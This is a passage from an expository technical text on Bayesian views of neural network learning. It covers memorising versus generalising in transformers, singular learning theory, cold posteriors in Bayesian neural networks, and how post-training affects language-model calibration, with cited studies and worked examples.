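Feder and Urbanke tested the two-coin network only on coins with a 0.2 or 0.8 probability of heads, where its predictions were within about 0.00001 bits of the exact Bayesian ones. Its predictions for a fair coin can only be inferred, and less securely than this close match suggests. A 0.8 coin gives between 45 and 55 heads in 100 tosses about once in 70 million sequences, and training used 1.28 million, so the training data almost certainly included no long, evenly balanced sequences. Short ones were common, since about one training sequence in 38 has 5 heads in its first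 10 tosses.

The other experiments on memorising and generalising described here also measured predictions and errors, not calibration. In the regression experiments, the network predicts a single number instead of a distribution, so it outputs no probabilities to check.

Another of Feder and Urbanke's tests comes closest to a direct measurement. They trained a network on sequences of 64 symbols, each of which stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other. They then tested it with the symbols' meanings shuffled, so that the two values were no longer independent. A Bayesian predictor that assumes independence cannot recover from this, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, its log loss was 2.30 bits per prediction higher than that of a predictor that knew the source, and the network's was 2.31 bits higher. In a second version of the test, the differences were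 1.039 and 1.040 bits.

In another test, the source changed after the first 256 symbols of a sequence. The Bayesian predictor treats the source as fixed, so it keeps averaging old evidence with new. When both values started to follow new rules, the network's extra loss 768 symbols later was still 0.350 bits per prediction, close to the 0.345 bits calculated for the Bayesian predictor.

These tests show that a network can continue to incur excess log loss from a false assumption it acquired in training, even when the sequence it is predicting contradicts that assumption. They do not show how much of the excess comes from miscalibration, because some of it also comes from lost information, and Feder and Urbanke did not separate the two.

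### When a network switches strategy

With only two urns, memorising is easy. With thousands, a network has to store much more in order to memorise, and the generalising strategy becomes almost as accurate. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this trade-off in three settings:

- Each task is an urn with several types of ball, and the network predicts the next draw.
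- Each task is a linear regression with its own coefficients. The sequence alternates inputs with noisy outputs, and the network predicts the outputs.
- Each task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. The sequence shows some labelled items and then a noisy copy of one of them, whose label the network must give.

In each setting, the researchers drew a fixed number of tasks, D, from a wider distribution and trained transformers only on those tasks. They then scored each network's predictions from 0, an exact match to the generalising Bayesian predictor, to 1, an exact match to the memorising one.

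The networks memorised when trained on few tasks and generalised when trained on many. With an intermediate number of tasks, they first behaved like the generalising predictor and later like the memorising one, so further training made them worse at new tasks. This is called transient generalisation.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the pattern by treating training as Bayesian updating between the two strategies. A strategy gains weight if it has a low loss on the training tasks and loses weight if it is complex. After N training steps, the log odds of memorising against generalising are

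log odds = γ N^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training tasks. K_G and K_M are their complexities, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The memorising predictor stores every task, so K_M grows with D. The loss term starts at zero and grows with training, while the complexity term stays fixed. The simpler strategy is therefore favoured at first, and the more accurate one catches up.

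The formula treats the network's output as an average of the two strategies' predictions, weighted by these odds. It has three free parameters: α controls how quickly the value of extra training declines, β how heavily complexity counts, and γ the overall strength of the evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to checkpoints from 11 training runs and also tested the formula on combinations of N and D left out of the fit.

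Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the exercise in 72 variants with different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions. In linear regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 in classification. The weights the formula gave the memorising strategy also correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the networks' positions on the scale between the two strategies, although the researchers had not fitted the formula to those positions.

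Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of training steps at which a network should switch:

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ (L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks delays the switch in two ways. It makes the memorising predictor more complex, and it narrows the gap in loss, because a large sample of tasks resembles the wider distribution. The exponent magnifies both effects. If α were 0.5, halving the loss gap would multiply the switching time N* by four. If the gap becomes tiny, N* can exceed any realistic amount of training. The measured switching times rose more than proportionally with the number of tasks, although the last two were later than the formula predicted.

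Wider networks memorised more readily. The fitted β fell roughly exponentially as the layers that process each position separately got wider, so complexity seems to matter less in a larger network. But the researchers refitted β for each width, so the formula describes this effect but doesn't predict it.

The formula's weights depend on the amount of training and the number of tasks but not on the current sequence, and this omission also matters for calibration. A Bayesian who considered both strategies possible would keep updating their weights as the sequence continued. After 55 reds in 100 draws, the sequence favours the generalising predictor by about two million to one, so this Bayesian would quickly abandon the memorising predictor's 0.8. Under the formula, a network that training has moved to the memorising strategy would keep using it regardless of the sequence. Wurgaft and colleagues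 tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, where the two accounts are hard to tell apart, and they list testing on new tasks as a next step.

### Loss and complexity in singular learning theory

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found the same switch and explained it with a different measure of complexity. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on linear regressions with eight coefficients. Each sequence contained 16 examples from a single regression. They varied the number of regressions in the training set from 1 to 32,768, and trained another network on a new regression for every sequence. Each larger set included the smaller ones, so they could compare all the networks on the same task.

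Networks trained on up to 128 regressions ended up behaving like the memorising predictor, and those trained on 362 or more like the generalising predictor, which in this setting is ridge regression. Networks trained on 182 or 256 ended up in between. With 16 to 128 regressions, generalisation was transient. The error on new regressions fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorising predictor.

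In a separate analysis, Carroll and colleagues identified the two strategies without specifying them in advance. They took all the networks' predictions throughout training and computed the directions in which they varied most. The second direction corresponded closely to the difference between ridge regression and memorising. The paths of networks trained on more regressions bent further towards ridge regression on the way to memorising.

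Their explanation comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. The theory measures a solution's complexity by its *local learning coefficient*, λ. As ε shrinks, the share of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own falls roughly like ε^λ. A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost equally well.

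Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two small examples. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the settings with loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is ½. With two such weights, λ would be 1. But if the loss for two weights is a²b², it is zero whenever either weight is zero, whatever the other's value, and λ is only ½.

A Bayesian posterior over weights favours a low λ for a simple reason. With n observations, the data can barely distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. Around a given solution, the share of settings that close is about n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n. The solution's score, which physicists call its free energy, is therefore approximately

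n × loss + λ log n

The solution with the lowest score gets the most posterior probability. The two terms correspond to the bits needed to encode a classifier's errors and the bits needed to name the classifier in the earlier proof. Here, though, the number of bits needed to name a solution depends on how precisely its weights must be set.

Suppose a memorising solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a generalising one but a λ that is 20 higher. The memorising solution is favoured once 0.01n exceeds 20 ln n, which happens at about 20,000 observations. The generalising solution is favoured by 84 natural-log units at 10,000 observations, and the memorising solution by 188 at 40,000. If the loss gap were only 0.001, the switch would happen at about 250,000 observations.

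This predicts how training depends on the number of regression tasks. With very few tasks, memorising should have a lower loss and a lower λ, so the network should memorise without generalising first. With an intermediate number, memorising should have a lower loss but a higher λ, so the network should generalise first and memorise later. With many tasks, the difference in loss should be so small that the switch to memorising comes very late.

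Carroll and colleagues checked this by estimating λ for the trained networks. They sampled weights close to each network's own and measured how much the loss rose on average. As expected, λ increased with the number of regressions among the memorising networks, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the number where transient generalisation began. Unexpectedly, it then levelled off above 32 regressions. They suggest that those networks may have learned only an incomplete version of the memorising strategy.

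The evidence is qualitative because Carroll and colleagues did not use the estimates to calculate when each network would switch. Their measure of complexity reflects what a network has to do more closely than compressed program size does, but it is harder to apply to an idealised strategy. The two studies measure complexity differently but agree about the trade-off, which supports the trade-off more than it supports either measure.

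### Does gradient descent select like a Bayesian?

Both explanations borrow from Bayesian inference, but these networks were trained by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the possible weights, changing them a little at each step to reduce the loss. Levine describes singular learning theory as exact for Bayesian learning, but says it is an open problem whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way.

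Wurgaft and colleagues found that evidence builds up more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. Under Bayes' rule, it would build up in proportion to the amount of data, which would mean α = 0 in their formula. The first term of that formula is the same as raising the likelihood to a power that shrinks as training continues, so the process resembles a tempered posterior more than an ordinary one.

A more serious difficulty is that some networks never switch. As long as memorising has any advantage in loss, Bayesian selection must eventually prefer it, yet Carroll and colleagues' networks with 362 or more regressions stayed with the generalising strategy until training ended. They offer four possible reasons:

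- The networks are too small to memorise that many tasks.
- Training stopped too early.
- Networks lose some of their ability to change as training goes on.
- Gradient descent does not select solutions as a Bayesian would.

Their preliminary analysis did not settle which of these is right.

Other experiments give some support to the first two. Wurgaft and colleagues report that, even with very many tasks, their urn networks drifted slowly towards memorising. This contradicts an earlier claim by Allan Raventós and colleagues that such networks only move closer to generalising. A network that seems never to switch may therefore be switching very slowly.

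More data cannot make a network learn a strategy that it is too small to carry out, as Feder and Urbanke's results illustrate. In one of their problems, the network had to discover a hidden pairing of symbols in each sequence. Two-layer networks remained 0.08 to 0.09 bits per prediction worse than the best Bayesian predictor, even after four times the original training. Eight-layer networks with the same amount of data came within about 0.002 bits of that predictor.

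Comparing strategies with equal loss is a more direct test, because the likelihood cannot separate them. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) used transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data omitted strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned.

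When Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on the original data, most learned to count and some learned to check the nesting. Exact Bayesian selection would usually favour one rule more strongly. At equal loss, the leading term in the posterior odds is the number of examples, n, raised to the difference in λ, so with 100,000 examples a difference of 1 would give odds of 100,000 to one. The split among trained networks is consistent with exact selection only if the two rules have almost the same λ, or if smaller terms in the theory matter. Otherwise, the random starting weights have more influence than they would under exact selection. Wang and Murfet say that the match between gradient descent and the posterior is a hypothesis, not a theorem.

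The analogy has been a better guide to the order in which networks learn things. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards, using a generalised posterior in which regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, replaces log loss. The extended theory predicts that agents learn simple policies with high regret before complex ones with low regret.

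One experiment tested the theory with an agent that had to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. During training, the agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese where it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, the regret fell sharply and the estimated λ, a measure of complexity, rose. This matches the theory, although many other accounts of learning would also predict that complexity rises as performance improves.

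Transformers also prefer simple explanations *within* a sequence, but that preference has a different source. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (*In-Context Occam's Razor*, 2025) trained transformers on two kinds of random sequence. In one kind, the next symbol depended only on the previous symbol, and in the other it depended on the previous three. A rule that uses three symbols can reproduce any pattern of the first kind, but the trained networks used only the previous symbol to predict sequences of that kind.

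An exact Bayesian would also prefer the simpler kind of source when the sequence is simple. With three symbols, the simpler kind has 3 sets of probabilities to learn and the more complex kind has 27. Because the more complex kind has its prior spread over many more possibilities, it gives a simple sequence a lower likelihood. Feder and Urbanke argue that, in problems like these, the preference comes from the mixture of sources in training, and a network acquires it by imitating the Bayesian predictor for that mixture. The preference is therefore not evidence that gradient descent itself favours simple solutions.

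Complexity in the sense of singular learning theory also depends on more than a solution's predictions. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) study computer programs whose instructions have a small chance of being misread. They show that two programs can compute the same function but respond differently to such errors, and so have different local geometry. A Bayesian posterior can then give one program more weight than the other, although their predictions are identical. A record of a network's training loss may therefore not be enough to work out which solution selection will favour.

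### Steering which solution a network learns

If loss and complexity determine which solution a network learns, changing the training data should change the solution, and the simplest change is to add tasks. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, 362 regression tasks were enough to keep a network on the generalising strategy until training ended. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula suggests that extra tasks may only postpone the switch away from that strategy, but a long enough delay would still leave the network generalising when training ends.

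Wang and Murfet tried a more targeted method on the bracket problem. They estimated how giving more weight to each training example would change λ for each of the two rules, and used the estimates to identify strings that should make one rule more complex than the other. They then generated more strings of those types, added them to the data and trained 100 new networks on each modified set. Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the additions give no direct evidence about which rule is right.

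| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With strings chosen to make nesting more complex | 0.004 |
| With strings chosen to make counting more complex | 0.497 |

A network scores close to 1 on the omitted strings if it checks the nesting and close to 0 if it counts. With the first kind of added string, all 100 networks learned to count. The second kind moved the networks towards checking the nesting, but the effect was weaker.

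Wang and Murfet intended the second intervention to raise λ for the counting rule, but λ fell for both rules, and it fell further for the nesting rule. The relative change still favoured nesting, so the result agrees with the general theory but counts against the detailed prediction. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not be accurate for changes this large.

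A counting network trained on the original data is probably also miscalibrated on the omitted strings. It fits the training data almost perfectly, so it presumably gives its answers probabilities close to 1, but nearly all of its answers on the omitted strings are wrong. This is again an inference, because Wang and Murfet report accuracy but not the network's probabilities.

The same approach worked on a language model with 3 million weights. Wang and Murfet changed how much the training loss counted words that repeat an earlier pattern in the text. Removing those words from the loss almost entirely prevented the network from forming the circuit that copies repeated patterns, and counting them more heavily made the circuit form sooner. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, applied a related calculation to a transformer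 that generates grids whose occupied sites must connect the bottom to the top. The calculation suggested that sparser grids would make this rule easier to learn, and networks trained mostly on sparse grids did learn it faster.

Timing may matter as much as the choice of examples. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a network that learned the features of animals and plants in stages, from broad categories to narrow ones. While it was learning to tell animals from plants, training on a dog improved its predictions about a sparrow. Once it was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made those predictions worse. Leaving an example out had the largest effect during the stage when, according to the theory, that example had the most influence. Wang and Murfet changed their data only once, before training began, and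 plan to adjust it during training in later work.

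## Experiments with tempered posteriors over neural network weights

It is still unclear how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian updating over a network's weights. Researchers can do that updating more directly by sampling from an approximate posterior, then vary the likelihood exponent η to see whether predictions improve. Predictions improved with η below 1 in the regression simulations, but with η above 1 in the first careful experiments on neural networks.

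### Averaging over weight settings

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network treats every possible setting as a hypothesis, usually with a normal prior centred on zero for each weight. Nobody can compute the predictive mixture exactly for a large network, so researchers sample settings from the posterior and average their predictions. They often do this sampling by adding random noise to gradient descent, which keeps the weights moving among settings that fit well.

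This literature measures tempering by a temperature T, which equals 1/η. A "cold" posterior has T below 1, so its exponent is above 1. At T = 0.1, each observation counts ten times. Many of the papers also temper the prior:

cold posterior ∝ (prior × likelihood)^(1/T)

With a normal prior, tempering the whole posterior is the same as tempering only the likelihood and multiplying the prior variance by the temperature T. The ranking of weight settings by posterior density is the same at every temperature, but a colder posterior concentrates more on the highest-ranked settings.

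### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from the posteriors of two networks. One was ResNet-20, an image network trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to sort them into ten classes. The other was trained on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. At temperature T = 1, both did worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way, but lowering the temperature improved both. The image network did best at temperatures below 0.1 and still beat the ordinary network at 0.0001. The review network did best between about 0.01 and 0.2.

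The effect had some precedent. Wenzel and colleagues list eight earlier papers that used cold posteriors, two of them by mistake at first.

They first checked whether poor sampling caused the effect. On small networks with data generated from the prior, where T = 1 should be best, their sampler's results matched those of a more exact one, and T = 1 was best. Changing the number of images per training step or extrapolating to an infinitely large sample of networks did not remove the effect. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because a typical network drawn from it put nearly all CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which is unrealistic. But none of the prior variances they tried removed the effect.

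### Labels cleaner than the model assumes

Aitchison (2020) argued in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that the likelihood was the main problem. People who build image benchmarks discard ambiguous pictures. Suppose S people label each picture independently, and a picture enters the data set only if they all agree. If a network gives a label probability p, the probability that all S people choose it is p^S. The likelihood of the published label is then the usual one raised to the power S, as in a tempered posterior with exponent S. The match is only approximate because a full calculation would include the discarded pictures.

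Aitchison tested this on galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One network was trained on 2,500 randomly chosen galaxies, and another on 2,500 that the volunteers largely agreed on. Lowering the temperature changed the test error by about 20% for the first network and by a factor of about three for the second.

Another test used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with about 50 labels each. Cooling helped a lot when the network saw one label per image, and far less when it saw all 50. This result follows partly from the setup, since 50 labels strengthen the likelihood about as much as an exponent of 50 would. Aitchison accepts this but replies that a Bayesian should use all the labels anyway. In a third test, adding random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels reduced the benefit of cooling, and with enough errors cooling did harm. This result is harder to dismiss, because a bad prior over the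 weights would not obviously produce it.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, also blame the assumed noise. In regression, a statistician can specify the noise level by setting a variance, but the standard likelihood for classification has no such setting. Suppose there are 100 classes, and the model starts by treating all assignments of probabilities to them as equally likely. After one label, the average probability of the labelled class is 2/101, or about 2%. Raising the likelihood to the power of 100 has the same effect as seeing that label 100 times, and increases the average to 101/200, or 50.5%. A real network's prior is not uniform, so these figures only illustrate how little a single label may change the model's predictions.

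As an alternative to tempering, Kapoor and colleagues added a prior that favours confident predictions on the training images, regardless of the predicted class. Temperature then hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, and T = 1 was close to the best, whereas the standard version needed T = 0.001. Specifying the noise level directly made cooling unnecessary, which is good evidence that the exponent had been compensating for a missing assumption about noise.

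Tempering also makes it hard to tell a bad likelihood from a bad prior. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argued that common priors overestimate the label noise in classification benchmarks. They showed that in Gaussian process regression, changing the temperature is exactly equivalent to changing the prior. But this exact equivalence doesn't hold for classification.

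### Data augmentation

Image networks usually train on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each picture, a practice called data augmentation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) reran the image experiment with the original code, with and without augmentation.

| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
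|---|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Without augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Cooling the posterior helped only with data augmentation, and Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the effect is "largely an artifact" of augmentation. But the cold posterior with augmentation was the best of the four compared, so someone who only wants good predictions has a reason to use it.

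The review network used no augmentation, so its result needs another explanation. When Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code with its default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with 81% in the 2020 paper. They also sampled from this network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that uses all the training data at every step and becomes exact if run for long enough. With this method, T = 1 gave better accuracy and log loss than any other temperature they tried.

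On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the same method at T = 1 reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for one ordinary network and 88.5% for an average of 50 ordinary networks. This took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. Nobody can be sure that such a sampler has found all the important weight settings, although separate runs mostly made similar predictions.

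Kapoor and colleagues worked out how augmentation weakens the likelihood. If each picture has K versions and every training step picks one at random, then over many steps each version contributes its likelihood raised to the power 1/K. An exponent of K would restore full weight to versions that were independent pieces of evidence, while identical copies would need no correction. Real augmentation falls in between, and more varied versions should need a lower temperature T. In their experiments, simple flips worked best at T = 1, random crops at 0.01 to 0.1, and AugMix, a very varied scheme, at 0.0001 or below. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) also concludes that tempering the likelihood is enough to correct for augmentation.

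Data augmentation does not fully explain the cold posterior effect. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues built likelihoods that include augmentation in a principled way, and the effect persisted. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data poorly, since people do not label a photograph by considering all its possible crops. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation, augmentation or the prior alone, which makes a single cause unlikely.

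### Underfitting and approximate posteriors

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect occurs only when the posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data too loosely. This account mostly describes what the other explanations have in common, rather than competing with them. A likelihood that is too weak causes underfitting, and a badly chosen prior can too.

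The effect of cooling also depends on how the posterior is approximated. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared seven methods on three image datasets, without augmentation. For each method, they tried four shapes of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The results depended heavily on the method and little on the shape of the prior. Cooling helped most with mean-field methods, which give each weight its own normal distribution and ignore correlations between weights. It mattered much less for methods that train a group of networks together and push them apart.

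Based on earlier work by Odgers and others, Cheng and colleagues suggest that this happens because mean-field methods can make the predictions vary too much even when they understate the uncertainty about the weights, and cooling partly corrects the excess variation. Since all seven methods are approximations, the comparison cannot show how the exact posterior would behave. It also kept the scale of each prior fixed, so it provides little evidence about better-designed priors.

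Cooling also helps in settings without human labels, where curated labels cannot be the cause. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian networks that learn to play simple video games from rewards. Across five temperatures, with 50 runs at each, colder posteriors clearly did better.

### When to raise the exponent and when to lower it

These results and the regression simulations can both be right, although they look inconsistent. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) notes that tempering the likelihood in regression gives the same posterior as changing the assumed noise variance from σ² to σ²/η. Raising the exponent η therefore amounts to assuming less noise.

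Suppose a quantity varies across cases with mean 0 and variance 1, and a forecaster gets one noisy measurement of it per case. The forecaster assumes that the noise also has variance 1. When the likelihood is raised to the power η, the estimate is η/(1 + η) times the measurement, and the forecaster expects a squared error of 1/(1 + η). The table compares this expected error with the actual error when the noise is larger or smaller than assumed.

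| Mean squared error | η = ¼ | η = 1 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by the forecaster | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Actual, if the noise variance is 4 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.60 |
| Actual, if the noise variance is ¼ | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

Ordinary Bayesian updating gives the measurement too much weight when the noise is larger than assumed, and too little when it is smaller. In the first case, its error of 1.25 is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring the measurement. In both cases, the exponent that minimises the error also makes the estimate reliable.

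The regression simulations resemble the case with more noise than assumed. At the informative points, the noise variance was twice the variance under the best single hypothesis. That ratio suggests an exponent of about 0.5, close to the one SafeBayes usually chose. Image benchmarks with clean labels resemble the case with less noise than assumed. Aitchison's experiment fits this account well, because adding label errors while changing nothing else made cooling harmful instead of beneficial.

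### Accuracy and calibration

Most of the experiments behind these explanations measured accuracy and log loss, neither of which isolates calibration. A few also reported the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling reduced this error and the Brier score in both of their networks.

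The miscalibration that cooling corrects can be underconfidence. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the posterior at T = 1 was somewhat underconfident, while the ordinary network was very overconfident. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss, but colder posteriors had slightly lower calibration errors, so the best temperature for accuracy and log loss need not be the best for calibration. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that a method based on a normal approximation around one trained network had good log loss but poor calibration, although they had tuned every method for accuracy, which may have affected this result.

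Good calibration of the mixture is also weak evidence that its members are well calibrated. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the probability that each sampled network gave to the correct label of a test image. For some images, it jumped between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from one network to the next. The average was well calibrated even though many of the individual networks were confidently wrong. In the regression simulations, too, the mixture was good by log loss while its members were bad, but the mixture of networks was also accurate.

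The T = 1 posterior lost that advantage on blurred and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where its accuracy fell to 70.9%, about the same as one ordinary network and well below the 77.0% of the 50-network average. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits with added noise, cooling the posterior to T = 0.001 raised its performance to the level of ordinary training. The best temperature can therefore depend on the test distribution as well as on the training labels.

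### Networks with one weight setting

Ordinary training produces a single weight setting, so there is no spread of hypotheses to sharpen. If the temperature applies to both the prior and the likelihood, the setting with the highest posterior density is the same at every temperature. Tempering only the likelihood changes that setting because it weakens weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Aitchison found that this helped a great deal in an image network trained by gradient descent without the layers that normalise its internal signals. The result concerns how strong the penalty should be and does not show that training acts like a cold posterior.

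An ordinary network cannot be assumed to behave like a sampled posterior. In Izmailov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the ordinary network and the T = 1 posterior chose the same class for only 85% of test images, while separate runs of the posterior sampler agreed on 94%.

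## Calibration measured in language models before and after post-training

Language models also have a single weight setting. Developers usually train them in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text by minimising log loss, so this stage selects by likelihood. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check for correctness. Either stage could make a deployed model overconfident, so researchers measure calibration before and after post-training.

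### Measuring confidence

A language model gives every next token a probability. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. For an open question, they can ask the same question many times and group the answers by meaning. If 14 of 20 answers name the same city, the model's confidence in that city is 70%. They can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "high". In a related method, called P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "true".

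Measuring a model's confidence from its token probabilities can give different results from asking it to write a percentage. Log loss scores token probabilities directly. Pretraining makes a written percentage resemble the text people would write there, which may not be an accurate estimate.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which weights each confidence group's gap by the group's share of the answers:

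ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an example with 100 answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The expected calibration error is 0.11. A model that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.65 would have an error of zero, because 65 of them are correct, but its confidence would not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Calibration error is therefore best read alongside a score that also reflects this ability, such as the Brier score.

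### Before and after post-training

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar models answered questions well but were not well calibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported much better calibration for Anthropic's pretrained models. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

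Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. These models looked miscalibrated, but adjusting a single temperature setting made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. This suggests that post-training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed a similar decline. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the figure showing this result.

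*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on six newer models with published base versions. It used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and measured confidence by token probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
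|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Accuracy and calibration error both rose in every model after post-training. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The conversational format accounts for only about 0.03 of that increase, and the rest appeared even when the post-trained models got the same plain prompt as the base models. The average Brier score also worsened, from 0.15 to 0.23, because overconfidence hurt the score more than the extra correct answers helped it. The small Gemma model had the largest calibration error, 0.42, which is what a model would have if it were certain of every answer and right 58% of the time.

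The researchers then presented each of the four options separately and asked the models how likely that option was to be right. With P(True), the average error rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 after post-training. With stated percentages, it rose from 0.39 to 0.61, so even the base models stated percentages badly, although their token probabilities were good. For comparison, a model that always stated 100% would have an error of 0.75, because three of every four options were wrong.

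Post-trained models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation attributed it to them rather than to the user. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True) and 27 with verbal ratings. The researchers presented every option both ways, so the apparent source carried no information about whether an answer was right. Kato describes this kind of incoherence between separate questions. Attributing the answer to the user reduced the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method.

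Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers and found, similarly, that base models were well calibrated on open questions. Post-training by reinforcement learning systematically made them miscalibrated. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer did too, as their theory predicts for cases where a model cannot easily predict its answer in advance.

These results may not describe the strongest current models. The six models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and companies rarely publish the base versions of their leading models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports notably poor calibration in another four open models trained on preferences, but poor calibration was one reason for choosing them, so they don't show how common the problem is.

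### What each stage selects for

Suppose a question has three possible answers, with a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being right, and nothing in the question narrows them down further. Expected log loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Answers sampled from those probabilities are right 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01).

Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is highest when the model always gives the first answer, which is right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of that answer from 0.6 towards 1. Accuracy improves, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.4, because the token probabilities still show how likely the model is to give each answer but no longer match how likely that answer is to be right.

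Training with preference-based rewards can also worsen calibration. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found that the reward models often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines another source of miscalibration, training that rewards agreement with the user.

A well-calibrated base model can still make false statements. If it had no information about someone's birthday, it would be calibrated if it gave each date a probability of 1/365, but almost every date it produced would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that, for arbitrary facts like this, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least the share of training facts that appear only once, apart from some small terms. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20%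 of birthdays wrong.

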